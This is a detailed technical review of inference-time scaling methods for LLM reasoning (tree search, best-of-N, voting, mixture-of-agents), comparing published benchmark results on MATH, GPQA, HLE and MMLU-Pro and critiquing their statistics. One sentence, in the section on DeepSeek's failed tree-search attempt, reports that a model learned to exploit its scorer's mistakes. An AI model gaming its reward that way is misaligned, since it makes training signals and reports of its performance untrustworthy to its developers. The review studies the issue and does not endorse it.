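The best-known success for tree search on maths is *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used two small models, one to write steps and one to score them. The first model writes each step in words and in Python, and the system discards any step whose code fails to run. This removes some bad branches without relying on a model's judgement, though code that runs can still be wrong.

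To train the scorer, Guan and colleagues ran many searches on problems with known answers. A solution earned +1 if its final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and every step on its path received the same credit. A step that appeared in six right solutions and two wrong ones therefore averaged 0.5. They considered these averages too noisy to use as exact targets, since it is hard to tell which of two correct steps is better. Instead, they used the averages only to pick the two best and two worst candidates at each point, and trained the scorer to prefer the best ones. They then ran more searches with the new scorer and trained both models on the results, completing four rounds on 747,000 problems.

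On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 58.8% to 89.4% with eight solutions per problem and 90.0% with 64. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 51.2% to 87.8% with eight solutions and 88.4% with 64. OpenAI's o1-preview, a much larger reasoning model, scored 85.5%.

These gains don't measure what search adds at test time, because the starting figures come from the original models and the final ones from models trained on the results of millions of searches. Going from eight solutions to 64 added only 0.6 points for either model. That increase may be small partly because the test had few problems left that the models could still learn to solve, but most of the improvement came before the search became large.

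*ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach and also tested it on science. Its scorer estimates progress as well as correctness. In a three-step solution with no errors, the target values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is wrong, the value drops from 1/3 to 1/9. The scores therefore distinguish a partial solution that is nearly finished from one that is merely free of mistakes so far, and the search can score a branch without completing it.

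The data for the science scorer came from 11,554 questions with worked solutions. Each solution was cut off after every step, and a weak model wrote alternative next steps, which were assumed to be wrong. This method takes little work, but it would be harder to justify with a stronger model, whose alternatives would often be right.

They tested the search on SciBench, a set of university-level problems in chemistry, physics and maths. Tree-of-thought here is a simpler tree search that uses the same scorer:

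| Model | One attempt | Tree-of-thought | ReST-MCTS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 12.7% | 15.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.9% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

Most of GLM4's gain came from using tree search of any kind. The gain also varied by subject, with GLM4 rising from 12.0% to 26.7% on one statistics textbook but staying at 7.5% on thermodynamics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama gained so little because small models are poor at writing one step at a time. All three models are long out of date, and a single attempt is a weak baseline for a search that uses many times the tokens.

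The comparison at equal token budgets is more informative. On SciBench questions, voting and best-of-N improved at first and then levelled off, while tree search reached a higher score. On MATH, tree search didn't consistently beat voting after one round of training. After more rounds, it reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for voting. The search procedure stayed the same, so the change came from better models, particularly a better scorer.

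### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its first reasoning model and abandoned it. The plan, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), was close to rStar-Math's. The model tagged its reasoning steps, a value model guided the search, and the solutions the search found became training data for both models.

The search ran into trouble at larger scale. The space of possible texts was far bigger than in chess, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, and the model then got stuck on solutions that were better than their neighbours but still wrong. The value model guided every step, so its errors affected everything the model wrote, and it was hard to train well enough for each round to improve on the last. DeepSeek also had trouble with process reward models, because it was unclear what counted as a step, automatic labels were unreliable, and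 the model learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

DeepSeek failed to make a model improve itself through repeated search. This doesn't show that tree search fails on language in general, though people sometimes cite it as proof. In the same account, DeepSeek accepts that tree search can help answer questions if a good value model already exists, and suggests combining search with long reasoning, but gives no scores for that. The account also doesn't explain why Guan and colleagues succeeded with a similar plan. They worked only on maths, used code to filter the steps, and required less of their scorer, and any of these could account for the difference.

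DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning that rewarded the final result, and the model learned to check its work, backtrack and try another approach within a single chain of thought. This does some of what tree search does, but needs no separate scorer or fixed definition of a step.

### When the step scores are unreliable

The most careful test of tree search against best-of-N is on maths. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares the two on 23 problem sets, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a process reward model built for it.

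| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Vote over 8 | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Beam search, keeping 4 | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

Tree search generated 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8 and scored no better. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree, reached a final answer only 53% of the time. At least one of the eight independent samples was right on 79.8% of the problems, so the model often produced a correct answer that the reward model failed to select.

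Cinquin and colleagues traced the result to the step scores. The correlation between a step's score and whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps before the end. A search makes its most important decisions early, when the scores are least reliable, while best-of-N can wait for complete solutions. Their version of Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions, which probably explains why it had the best average rank among the search methods.

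One strange result lowers tree search's average accuracy. On the science and maths questions from MMLU, tree search scored 31.7%, while best-of-8 scored 74.0% and beam search, with the same reward model, scored 73.6%. A score this close to guessing looks more like a technical fault than a weakness of the method. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, which is still a tie, and tree search uses 11 times the tokens. But the excluded set is the one most like GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro.

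The strongest evidence for tree search comes from the hardest problems. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, tree search solved 15 and best-of-8 solved 9, though the eight independent samples included a right answer to 13. The totals for each year imply that tree search solved at least one problem in each that all eight samples missed. But at the average token ratio, tree search had a budget worth about 87 samples, and that many independent samples would probably also have solved problems that the eight missed.

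In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to tree search. They compared best-of-N, voting, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search on two sets of maths problems, with limits on both generation and running time. Tree search was the most accurate when compute was plentiful, but best-of-N was the practical choice when it was scarce.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Cinquin and colleagues used a reward model trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, and its scores were more accurate on those two sets than on the others. Tree search slightly outperformed best-of-8 on both, by 96.7% to 96.4% on GSM8K and by 89.1% to 88.2% on MATH. Chen and colleagues also used maths problems both to train their reward models and to test the search. A plausible explanation is that tree search helps when the reward model scores that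 kind of problem accurately and there is compute to spare. An exam that ranges from organic chemistry to Hebrew grammar is unlikely to meet the first condition.

### Searching over whole answers

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, avoided the problem of scoring half-finished work by making every node a complete answer. At each step, its method, AB-MCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search), either writes a new answer or revises an existing one. Repeated sampling alone can't improve an answer that is nearly right, and repeated revision alone can use up all its attempts revising a bad first answer.

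AB-MCTS replaces the selection rule above with random sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over the quality of each option's result, draws one number from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes tries options with a mediocre average but high uncertainty. A version with several models uses the same method to choose which model writes the next answer.

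Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* tested the method on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The models wrote the rule as a Python program, and the score was the share of example pairs it got right.

With 250 calls to o4-mini per puzzle, repeated sampling found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles and AB-MCTS found one for 27.5%. Their results began to differ clearly after about 50 calls. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to AB-MCTS raised its success rate above 30%. On one puzzle that none of the three models had solved alone, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program and the other two used it to reach a correct one.

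This is the most direct evidence that a search can find answers that independent attempts miss, because both methods used the same number of calls. It is still modest, since the lead over repeated sampling is about five puzzles out of 120. The figures also measure coverage, not the accuracy of a final answer. When it had to submit two answers, the three-model version scored 19.2%, so it lost more than a third of its successes in the final selection.

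The puzzles also come with solved examples of the hidden rule. A program that fails on those examples is certainly wrong, and running it takes almost no compute. GPQA and HLE questions have no such examples, so AB-MCTS would need a model to score each answer. The earlier figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro checking answers on HLE suggest that those scores would often be wrong.

### The evidence on expert exams

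Zhang and colleagues reported GPQA Diamond scores for single attempts by models trained on solutions from tree search, with no search during the exam itself. After two rounds of training, Llama-3-8B went from 27.3% to 27.8%, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 27.8% to 28.8%, and SciGLM-6B from 23.7% to 31.8%. The first two gains amount to one and two questions. The third is 16 questions, which is more encouraging, although SciGLM started below the 25% that guessing would score. Without this training, Llama scored 31.3% when the prompt included a few worked examples, which is better than its trained version did. The training questions were mainly maths, so it isn't surprising that little carried over.

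Very few scores for tree search on GPQA or HLE were published in 2026. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey from August 2026, names compute and the quality of the scores that guide the search as the two main obstacles. It adds that automatic methods for training step scorers are still limited to narrow areas such as maths. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* identified much the same problems in 2025.

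Better scores on reward-model tests may not solve this. Liu and colleagues warn that a scorer's accuracy at telling good solutions from bad ones doesn't always predict how well it will guide a search. A search keeps producing new partial solutions, so it can run into scoring errors that a fixed test set never exposes. The most relevant attempt to cover more subjects is VersaPRM, a process reward model trained on reasoning from many fields. Researchers have used it to guide tree search on MMLU-Pro.

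## What happened when all four methods answered the same 100 questions?

In February 2025, Drori and colleagues tested all four methods on the same 100 HLE questions, using OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, the latter on its high setting. They reported that best-of-N raised accuracy on the exam from 8% to 37%. That would have been a high score at the time, since OpenAI's Deep Research, which could browse the web and run code, scored 26.6%.

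| Method | Setting | o3-mini (high) | o1 | Average time per question with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 3 samples | 37% | 21% | 35 seconds |
| Tree search | 2 simulations | 28% | 10% | 84 seconds |
| Mixture-of-agents | 3 proposals | 19% | 10% | 96 seconds |
| Voting | 5 samples | 18% | 12% | 99 seconds |

In a single attempt, o1 scored 9.1% on the full exam and o3-mini scored 13.0%, though o3-mini answered only the text questions because it can't read images.

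Best-of-N came first with both models. Tree search came second with o3-mini but tied for last with o1. The standard error of each score is between 3 and 5 points, so the order of the other three methods could easily be luck.

### How the software ran each method

The experiment used OptiLLM, an open-source program that sits between a user and a model and turns one request into several. Drori and colleagues kept its default settings. Sharma, who developed OptiLLM, describes three of the methods in *Patched MOA*, and his versions differ somewhat from the standard ones.

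In best-of-N, the model writes three answers and then scores each one itself. There is no separate verifier.

In mixture-of-agents, the model writes three answers and a critique of each, then reads everything and writes a final answer. Because only one model is used, this is closer to Self-MoA with a round of criticism than to a mixture of different models. Drori and colleagues define mixture-of-agents as a weighted average of several models' outputs, but the software doesn't do this.

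Of the four methods, tree search differs most from its standard form. Each node is a conversation rather than a partial solution. The model writes three answers, asks a follow-up question about each, replies to those questions, and then scores the conversations. Drori and colleagues describe their tree search as restarting from an intermediate step in the chain of thought. But the chains of thought of o1 and o3-mini are hidden, so the program had no intermediate steps to restart from. The results therefore provide little evidence about searching over reasoning steps.

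Two simulations are also too few for the scores to guide the search. Sharma estimates that tree search with these settings still takes 32 times as much compute as a single answer, compared with 8 times for mixture-of-agents and 4 times for best-of-N.

Voting is the least well documented of the four. OptiLLM describes it only as "an advanced self-consistency method" and offers ordinary majority voting as a separate add-on. It doesn't explain how the method matches answers. The matching rule should matter little for option letters, but it could make free-form answers lose votes.

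The methods ranked differently on a chat test run with the same software. Sharma ran three of them with GPT-4o-mini on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark designed to predict which chatbots people prefer. The model scored 74.1 alone, 74.8 with tree search, 75.0 with best-of-N and 85.6 with mixture-of-agents. The first three scores are within each other's margins of error. Mixture-of-agents led clearly on this test but scored about half as much as best-of-N on HLE, probably because completeness is rewarded in chat but not on an exam.

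### Results by subject

These are the numbers of right answers with o1:

| Subject | Questions | Best-of-N | Tree search | Mixture-of-agents | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Biology and medicine | 21 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Computer science and AI | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Humanities | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Physics | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chemistry | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
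| Engineering | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 21 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Most of these numbers are too small to compare. In biology, best-of-N got 4 of 21 questions right, or 19%, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 8% to 40% (the 95% Wilson interval). The other three methods each got 2 of 21, which is compatible with 3% to 29%. These ranges overlap so much that the biology results can't show which method is better. In chemistry, one right answer out of six is compatible with 3% to 56%.

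The methods differed most clearly in mathematics. Best-of-N answered eight maths questions correctly, including the two that voting got right and the two that tree search got right, so it beat each of them by six. If two equally good methods differed on six questions, all six would favour the same method about 3% of the time. This is some evidence for best-of-N in maths, but with eight subjects and several pairs of methods to compare, one or two results like this could appear by chance.

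Choosing a different method for each subject would barely have helped. Even someone who picked the best of the eight methods in each subject after seeing the results would have scored only 24, three more than best-of-N alone. (The other four methods included a theorem prover and a method called LEAP, which has the model learn principles from examples.)

### What the individual answers show

Drori and colleagues list each method's result with o1 on every question, so the methods can be compared more precisely than by their totals. Best-of-N was right on 14 questions that tree search got wrong, and the reverse was true on 3. The split was 15 to 4 against mixture-of-agents and 13 to 3 against voting. Equally good methods would produce splits this uneven only 1 or 2% of the time, so best-of-N's lead over these three with o1 is probably not just luck, whatever caused it. Its lead over LEAP, which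 scored 18%, is much less secure because the split was only 10 to 7.

The list has a few small inconsistencies. It shows 11 right answers for voting, but the subject table shows 12, and the missing one is in physics. It also marks mixture-of-agents wrong on question 37, although its answer, F, matches the key. These may be typing errors. They are too small to erase best-of-N's lead, but about as large as the differences among the other three methods.

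Tree search ended in an error, without an answer, in 12 of its first 50 runs, including four in maths and four in biology. Of the 38 runs that finished, 5 were right. At that rate, the failed runs would have added only one or two right answers. The errors are too few to explain why tree search scored 28% with o3-mini but 10% with o1.

With o1, tree search got ten multiple-choice questions right but none of the 30 free-form ones. Best-of-N got six of the free-form questions right, and the other two methods got three each. One possible reason is that the last reply in each tree search conversation answers a follow-up question, so it may not restate the final answer. A missing answer would count as wrong.

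The running times depend on the software as well as the methods. OptiLLM lists voting, but not the other three methods, as working with services that return only one answer per request. This suggests that it draws the five samples for voting one after another, at about 20 seconds each. Drawing them in parallel would be much faster.

Running longer didn't reliably produce better answers. On question 28, a maths problem, the vote took almost 13 minutes, mixture-of-agents more than 10 and best-of-N about 4. All eight methods answered D, but the answer key lists C.

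### When every method disagrees with the answer key

On nine questions, including question 28, all eight methods gave the same answer and it didn't match the key. Another of the nine is question 6, in biology, where every method answered C and the key has H. On 23 of the first 50 questions, the four main methods agreed on an answer that didn't match the key.

Some of these answer keys may be wrong. Seven of the nine questions are in biology or chemistry, the subjects in which reviewers have disputed HLE's answer key most. But unanimous wrong answers are also likely, because the exam's organisers removed the questions that leading models could answer. All eight methods used o1, so their answers are far from independent. An expert would have to check each question to tell whether the key is wrong or the methods share an error.

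The methods can gain little on these questions if nearly every sample has the same wrong answer. A vote across all eight methods scored only 10%.

At least one of the four main methods was right on 31 questions, and at least one of all eight methods was right on 37. The 37 matches o3-mini's best-of-N score by coincidence. For maths olympiad problems and visual puzzles, Drori and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any method solved it, because they could check those answers automatically. They explicitly ruled this out for most HLE questions, which have no such check.

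### Where the rise from 8% to 37% comes from

The 8% doesn't appear in any of Drori and colleagues' results tables, but it matches the score Phan and colleagues reported for a single attempt by o1 on the full exam. The 37% is for best-of-3 with o3-mini on the sample of 100 questions, so the two figures differ in model, method and questions.

Comparing each model with itself gives a smaller rise, from 13% to 37% for o3-mini and from 9% to 21% for o1. But these figures still compare scores on the sample with scores on the full exam. The comparison lacks a single plain attempt by each model on the same 100 questions, which would have taken less compute than any other part of the experiment.

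The sample's mix of questions differs from the exam's. It has 70 multiple-choice questions, but only 24% of the public exam is multiple choice, so a simple random sample of 100 would have about 24, give or take 4. It also has 27 maths questions instead of the expected 41 or so, and 21 in biology and medicine instead of about 11. The exam had 3,000 questions at the time and was later cut to 2,500, but removing 500 questions can't explain a gap this large. The first 70 questions in the list are all multiple choice and the last 30 are all free-form, so the team may have drawn the two types separately.

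The type of question made a large difference for one model but not the other:

| Best-of-3 | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 30 of 70 (43%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| o1 | 15 of 70 (21%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

If o3-mini kept these success rates on an exam with 24% multiple choice, it would score

0.24 × 43% + 0.76 × 23% = 28%.

The margin of error is about 12 points either way, mainly because there are only 30 free-form questions. This would still be well above 13%, but it would cut o3-mini's apparent gain from 24 points to 15.

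Best-of-3 got 16 more questions right with o3-mini than with o1. Oddly, only one of the 16 was in maths. Thirteen came from multiple-choice questions in other subjects, where o3-mini got 24 of 57 right and o1 got 11. Lucky guesses are most likely on these questions.

### Could three samples really reach 37%?

Best-of-3 can't score above its coverage, which is the share of questions that at least one of the three attempts gets right. If a model is right on 13% of attempts, coverage is at most 3 × 13% = 39%, and it reaches that only if no two attempts succeed on the same question.

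The limit is lower for independent samples. If every question were equally hard, three samples would cover 1 − 0.87³ = 34% of them, and differences in difficulty can only reduce that. For example, a model that solves 26% of the questions half the time and never solves the rest also averages 13%, but three samples would cover only 23%. Even a perfect selector would therefore not be expected to reach 37% at o3-mini's full-exam success rate.

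The possible explanations are that the sample was easier than the exam, that the selector was almost perfect, and that the selection used the answer key. More than one could be true.

The 100 questions may have been easier for o3-mini than the full exam. Voting and mixture-of-agents scored 18% and 19% on them, so a single attempt might have scored more than 13%. If it scored 18%, the limit for three independent attempts would be 45%. The evidence that the questions were easier is weaker for o1. Five of the seven methods other than best-of-N scored between 10% and 12%, close to o1's 9.1% on the full exam, though LEAP's 18% suggests the questions were easier.

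Almost perfect selection is harder to believe, because the model was probably judging its own answers. If a checker as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the HLE test described earlier chose among three samples that are each right 13% of the time, accuracy would rise to only about 18%.

The same question arises with o1. A perfect selector choosing among the final answers from voting, mixture-of-agents and tree search would have been right on 23 questions. Best-of-3 was right on 21, with only three samples to choose from. The comparison isn't exact, because voting and merging tend to discard rare right answers that might survive among three raw samples. Even so, the best-of-3 selector must have made very few mistakes. On question 34, in biology, best-of-3 returned E, which matches the answer key, while the other seven methods all answered C.

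OptiLLM also reports much smaller gains from CePO, a related method from the chip company Cerebras that combines best-of-N with planning and self-criticism. CePO raised Qwen3-8B's GPQA score from 59.3% to 62.5% and Qwen3-32B's from 66.8% to 70.0%. The models and the exam are different, so this doesn't contradict the HLE result, but it makes a 24-point gain from three samples look unusual.

### Did the selection use the answer key?

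Drori and colleagues don't explain how best-of-3 scored its HLE samples. They call the procedure "rejection sampling", which they define as keeping the answers that a verifier accepts, but they describe best-of-N itself as the imperfect verifier and don't say what accepted the answers. If the program compared each sample with the answer key, the result would be coverage, not accuracy.

o3-mini's 43% on multiple choice is close to what guessing could produce under such a rule, since three blind guesses at a six-option question would include the right letter 42% of the time. But o1 scored only 21% on the same questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

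Other evidence points towards ordinary self-scoring. It is the default in OptiLLM. Drori and colleagues put the compute for best-of-N at 2N times that of a single attempt, which fits one scoring call for each sample. Comparing letters with a key would take almost no compute. They also recognised that they couldn't count an HLE question as solved just because one method had solved it.

With o1, best-of-3 also made mistakes that would be surprising if it had the answer key. In the detailed list, it was wrong on 3 of the 11 questions that voting got right. A selector with the key would miss one of these questions only if all three of its samples were wrong, even though the right answer had won a vote among five other samples from the same model. On question 75, a humanities question, best-of-3 was wrong while voting and two other methods were right.

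Self-scoring on a fairly easy sample seems the most likely explanation, but the published results aren't enough to confirm or rule it out. Doing so would require the three samples and their scores for each question, along with single attempts on the same 100 questions. Drori and colleagues promised to release their system on publication. They also don't list o3-mini's individual answers, so nobody can repeat the checks above on the headline result.

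### Sixteen samples on ten questions

The experiment was small because it was expensive. Drori and colleagues put the price of one attempt at more than a dollar per question. Best-of-N costs 2N times as much as one attempt, so best-of-3 would cost over $600 for the 100 questions and best-of-16 over $3,200.

They therefore tested larger numbers of samples, up to 16, on only ten questions. With 16 samples, o1 got four right and o3-mini got five. Five out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 24% to 76%, so ten questions are too few to show how accuracy grows with more samples.

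The ten questions are also unlikely to be a random sample of the exam. All ten are multiple choice. If 24% of the exam were multiple choice, a random sample of ten would be all multiple choice less than once in a million times. The questions' ID codes also look like a common type that begins with the time of creation. If so, eight of the ten were created within the same seven hours in September 2024, while other HLE questions in the paper date from as late as December.

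## Which method gains most for the same compute?

Two studies compared voting with mixture-of-agents over a range of budgets and reached opposite conclusions. Wunderlich and colleagues at the University of Göttingen found that mixture-of-agents, which merges answers, beats voting on them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, found that voting beats mixture-of-agents, best-of-N and repeated revision. Neither team tested Monte Carlo tree search.

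### Merging ahead of voting on MMLU-Pro

Wunderlich and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B, a non-reasoning model from 2024, on 1,000 randomly chosen MMLU-Pro questions. They tested voting, mixture-of-agents, debate and self-refinement, but not best-of-N. Their mixture used one model in every role, like Self-MoA. In debate, several copies of the model answer, read each other's answers and update their own, and a vote decides the final answer. In self-refinement, the model criticises a single answer and rewrites it.

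| Method | Setting | Model calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | | 1 | 64.3% |
| Voting | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 3 proposers, 2 layers | 4 | 70.1% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

These are the best scores for voting and debate with up to about 20 times the compute of one answer. Voting levelled off at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest amount of compute it was given. Self-refinement used more compute than a single answer and scored lower.

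The mixture did best when it had one more proposer than layers (three proposers and two layers, four and three, or five and four). Adding more of either beyond that tended to lower accuracy. Wunderlich and colleagues checked this rule on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. In each check, two of the three settings were among the most efficient they tried. The rule is a sensible starting point, but it is based on only three settings of one model family.

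Extra rounds of debate were less useful than extra layers. The best debate score always came from two rounds, possibly because each round adds its exchanges to the agents' input. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with mixed teams of small models. Their accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed flat up to five. The study also compared debate with a nine-sample vote on the same budget, across 23 small models. Debate raised MMLU accuracy by 6.6 points over a single answer, but its advantage over the vote was indistinguishable from zero.

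### What counts as the same compute

Wunderlich and colleagues measure cost as estimated running time. For each model call they calculate

reading time = max(2PT₁/F, Pb/(BM))

writing time = T₂ × max(2P/F, Pb/(BM)).

P is the number of parameters, b the number of bytes per parameter, T₁ the number of tokens read and T₂ the number written. F is the processors' combined number of operations per second, M is their combined memory bandwidth, and B is the number of requests they handle at once. The first term in each bracket is the time for the arithmetic, and the second is the time to load the model's weights from memory. The two happen in parallel, so only the longer one counts.

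Writing a token is slower than reading one because the processors must load all the weights again for every new token. With the study's values (70 billion parameters at half a byte each, eight A100 processors and 16 requests at once), reading a token takes about 0.014 milliseconds and writing one takes about 0.18 milliseconds, or 12.5 times as long.

This favours mixture-of-agents, which reads far more than voting does. Suppose that a question has 200 tokens and each answer has 400. The table gives the cost of two mixtures as a multiple of the cost of one answer:

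| What counts as cost | 3 proposers, 2 layers | 5 proposers, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Written tokens only | 4 | 16 |
| The Göttingen formula | 4.2 | 20 |
| Written tokens at five times the price of read ones | 4.5 | 26 |
| All tokens equally | 6 | 53 |

The larger mixture should be compared with a vote over 20 samples under the Göttingen formula, but with a vote over 53 if all tokens count equally, as in the last row. The formula itself would weight tokens read and tokens written almost equally if the processors handled 200 or more requests at once, as a busy service might. The choice of weighting affects the smaller mixture much less, because only one of its calls reads other answers.

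A fairer count of the compute used for reading might not have changed the result here, because voting had already stopped improving at ten samples. It would matter more for a model that keeps improving with more votes.

### Good proposers matter more than a good aggregator

In the mixture with five proposers and four layers, Wunderlich and colleagues replaced some of the 70B models with 8B ones:

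| | 8B proposers | 70B proposers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B aggregator | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| 70B aggregator | 52.9% | 71.4% |

Shrinking the proposers lowered the score by 18.5 points, compared with 1.8 for shrinking the aggregator. The large model scored 64.3% when it answered alone, about 11 points higher than when it read the small models' answers first. The aggregator seems to have followed bad proposals even on questions it could have solved itself.

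Mixing large and small proposers didn't help either. Three large and two small proposers in four layers scored 67.5%, while three large proposers in two layers scored 70.1%. A small aggregator saves little compute, because the aggregator makes only one of the 16 calls.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. No setting with the 8B model reached 53%, even those that used more compute than a single answer from the 70B model. Storing the weights at reduced precision may have hurt the smaller model more, but the gap of over 11 points between the models is larger than any method's gain with the 70B model.

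### Is the 2.7-point lead real?

Mixture-of-agents led voting by 71.4% to 68.7%. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin on each score is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/1,000),

or about 2.8 points. The two ranges overlap, but this doesn't settle the matter, because both methods answered the same questions.

A paired test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two methods got right. If there are D of these, chance alone would produce a lead of around √D, so mixture-of-agents' lead of 27 questions is significant at the 5% level when D is below about 190. D would be about 420 for two unrelated systems with these scores, but it should be far lower, perhaps 100 to 150, for two methods that use the same model. The lead would therefore probably be significant in a paired test.

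Wunderlich and colleagues tried 34 configurations and picked the best of each method on the same questions they used for the final scores, which tends to inflate the winning scores. If ten settings have the same true accuracy and their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Voting has only the number of samples to adjust, while mixture-of-agents has proposers and layers, so it has more chances of a lucky high score. Several neighbouring settings also beat voting, which is somewhat reassuring, but a better test would choose the settings on half the questions and compare them on the other half.

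*PACE* (2026) ran a paired comparison on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, following a plan fixed before anyone analysed the results. It compared each method's accuracy with that of voting using the same number of tokens. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting (95% interval 2.7 to 11.6). Debate scored 1.5 points below, which could easily be chance.

The size of the gap depended on the accounting. When *PACE* counted only written tokens, the mixture's deficit shrank to 4.8 points (0.8 to 8.7). When the vote was limited to eight samples, the deficit shrank to 4.5 points and the interval just included zero. None of these choices put mixture-of-agents ahead. Both studies used MMLU-Pro, so their disagreement can't be due to a difference in exams, and the Göttingen result looks less general than its authors' advice suggests.

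These comparisons need large exams. A 2.7-point lead on GPQA Diamond would be about five questions. Even if the methods differed on only those five, one method or the other would get all five right by chance about 6% of the time, so the lead would not be significant at the 5% level in a paired test.

### Voting ahead on GPQA and maths

Wang and colleagues tested 11 models on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, plus a programming test where voting isn't possible. Five were non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and six were reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview and five smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 itself in some tests. They drew 100 samples per question from the reasoning models and 256 from the others.

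Wang and colleagues found that voting beat almost every other method with the two reasoning models they examined most closely. With Llama-3.3-70B, some of the more complex methods occasionally beat voting. They give the GPQA scores only as points on graphs, so the exact size of voting's lead is unclear. They also ran the revision methods only once because of the cost, so those curves are noisy.

All five people who introduced mixture-of-agents in 2024 were on this team, so it had no obvious reason to favour voting.

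Best-of-N was at a disadvantage because each model judged its own answers. The model scored every answer three times from −100 to +100, with instructions to be very harsh, and the method averaged the scores. We can therefore infer little from this result about best-of-N with a stronger model as the verifier.

Wang and colleagues also found a plateau, which they call the "reasoning floor", that non-reasoning models don't rise above. Llama-3.3-70B improved with more samples, but even with 256 it didn't match a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When Wang and colleagues cut the trained model's chain of thought short and made it answer immediately, its accuracy fell towards that of the non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models were competitive only at compute budgets too small for a long chain of thought.

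In the reasoning models, chains of thought that led to right answers tended to be shorter than those that led to wrong answers to the same question, and used fewer words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "perhaps". A simple classifier based on these words predicted correctness fairly well, but it may have done so partly by recognising which questions were hard, so it might not be good at choosing between answers to the same question.

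### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results conflict less for non-reasoning models than their headlines suggest. Wunderlich and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models, and Wang and colleagues also found that Llama gained more from complex methods than the reasoning models did. A reasoning model already checks and revises its work within one attempt, so an aggregator has less to add. Wang and colleagues suggest that outside revision can distract a reasoning model from a good line of thought. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

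The number of settings each team tried probably matters too. The Göttingen team searched for the best combination of proposers and layers. Wang and colleagues don't state how many of either they used, so their mixture may have been far from its best setting. Their votes used up to 256 samples, while the Göttingen votes used at most 20 times the compute of one answer.

The type of model can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues report that voting was also the best overall choice for non-reasoning models, though other methods sometimes beat it. They also used different exams. AIME's free-form answers suit voting, but voting also came out ahead on GPQA Diamond.

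For reasoning models, the evidence therefore favours voting. Mixture-of-agents may be slightly better for non-reasoning models with the right settings, but *PACE* shows that it can also be clearly worse.

### Variations on the vote

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-agents, but they did test whether it helps to favour short or long attempts. "First finish" starts several attempts at once, stops when the first few are complete, and votes among those. "Last finish" votes among the longest attempts. These are their scores on GPQA Diamond with eight attempts, or a beam eight wide:

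| Model | Vote over all 8 | First finish | Last finish | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | 73.7% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 70.7% | 71.2% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.2% | 63.1% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 66.2% | 61.6% | 68.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.6% | 52.5% | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 58.1% | 48.5% | 53.0% | 56.6% |
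| DAPO-32B | 54.0% | 55.1% | 53.5% | |

The plain vote was best or tied for best with five of the eight models, and it was never more than three questions behind. First finish nearly matched it with some models but lost 12 points with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

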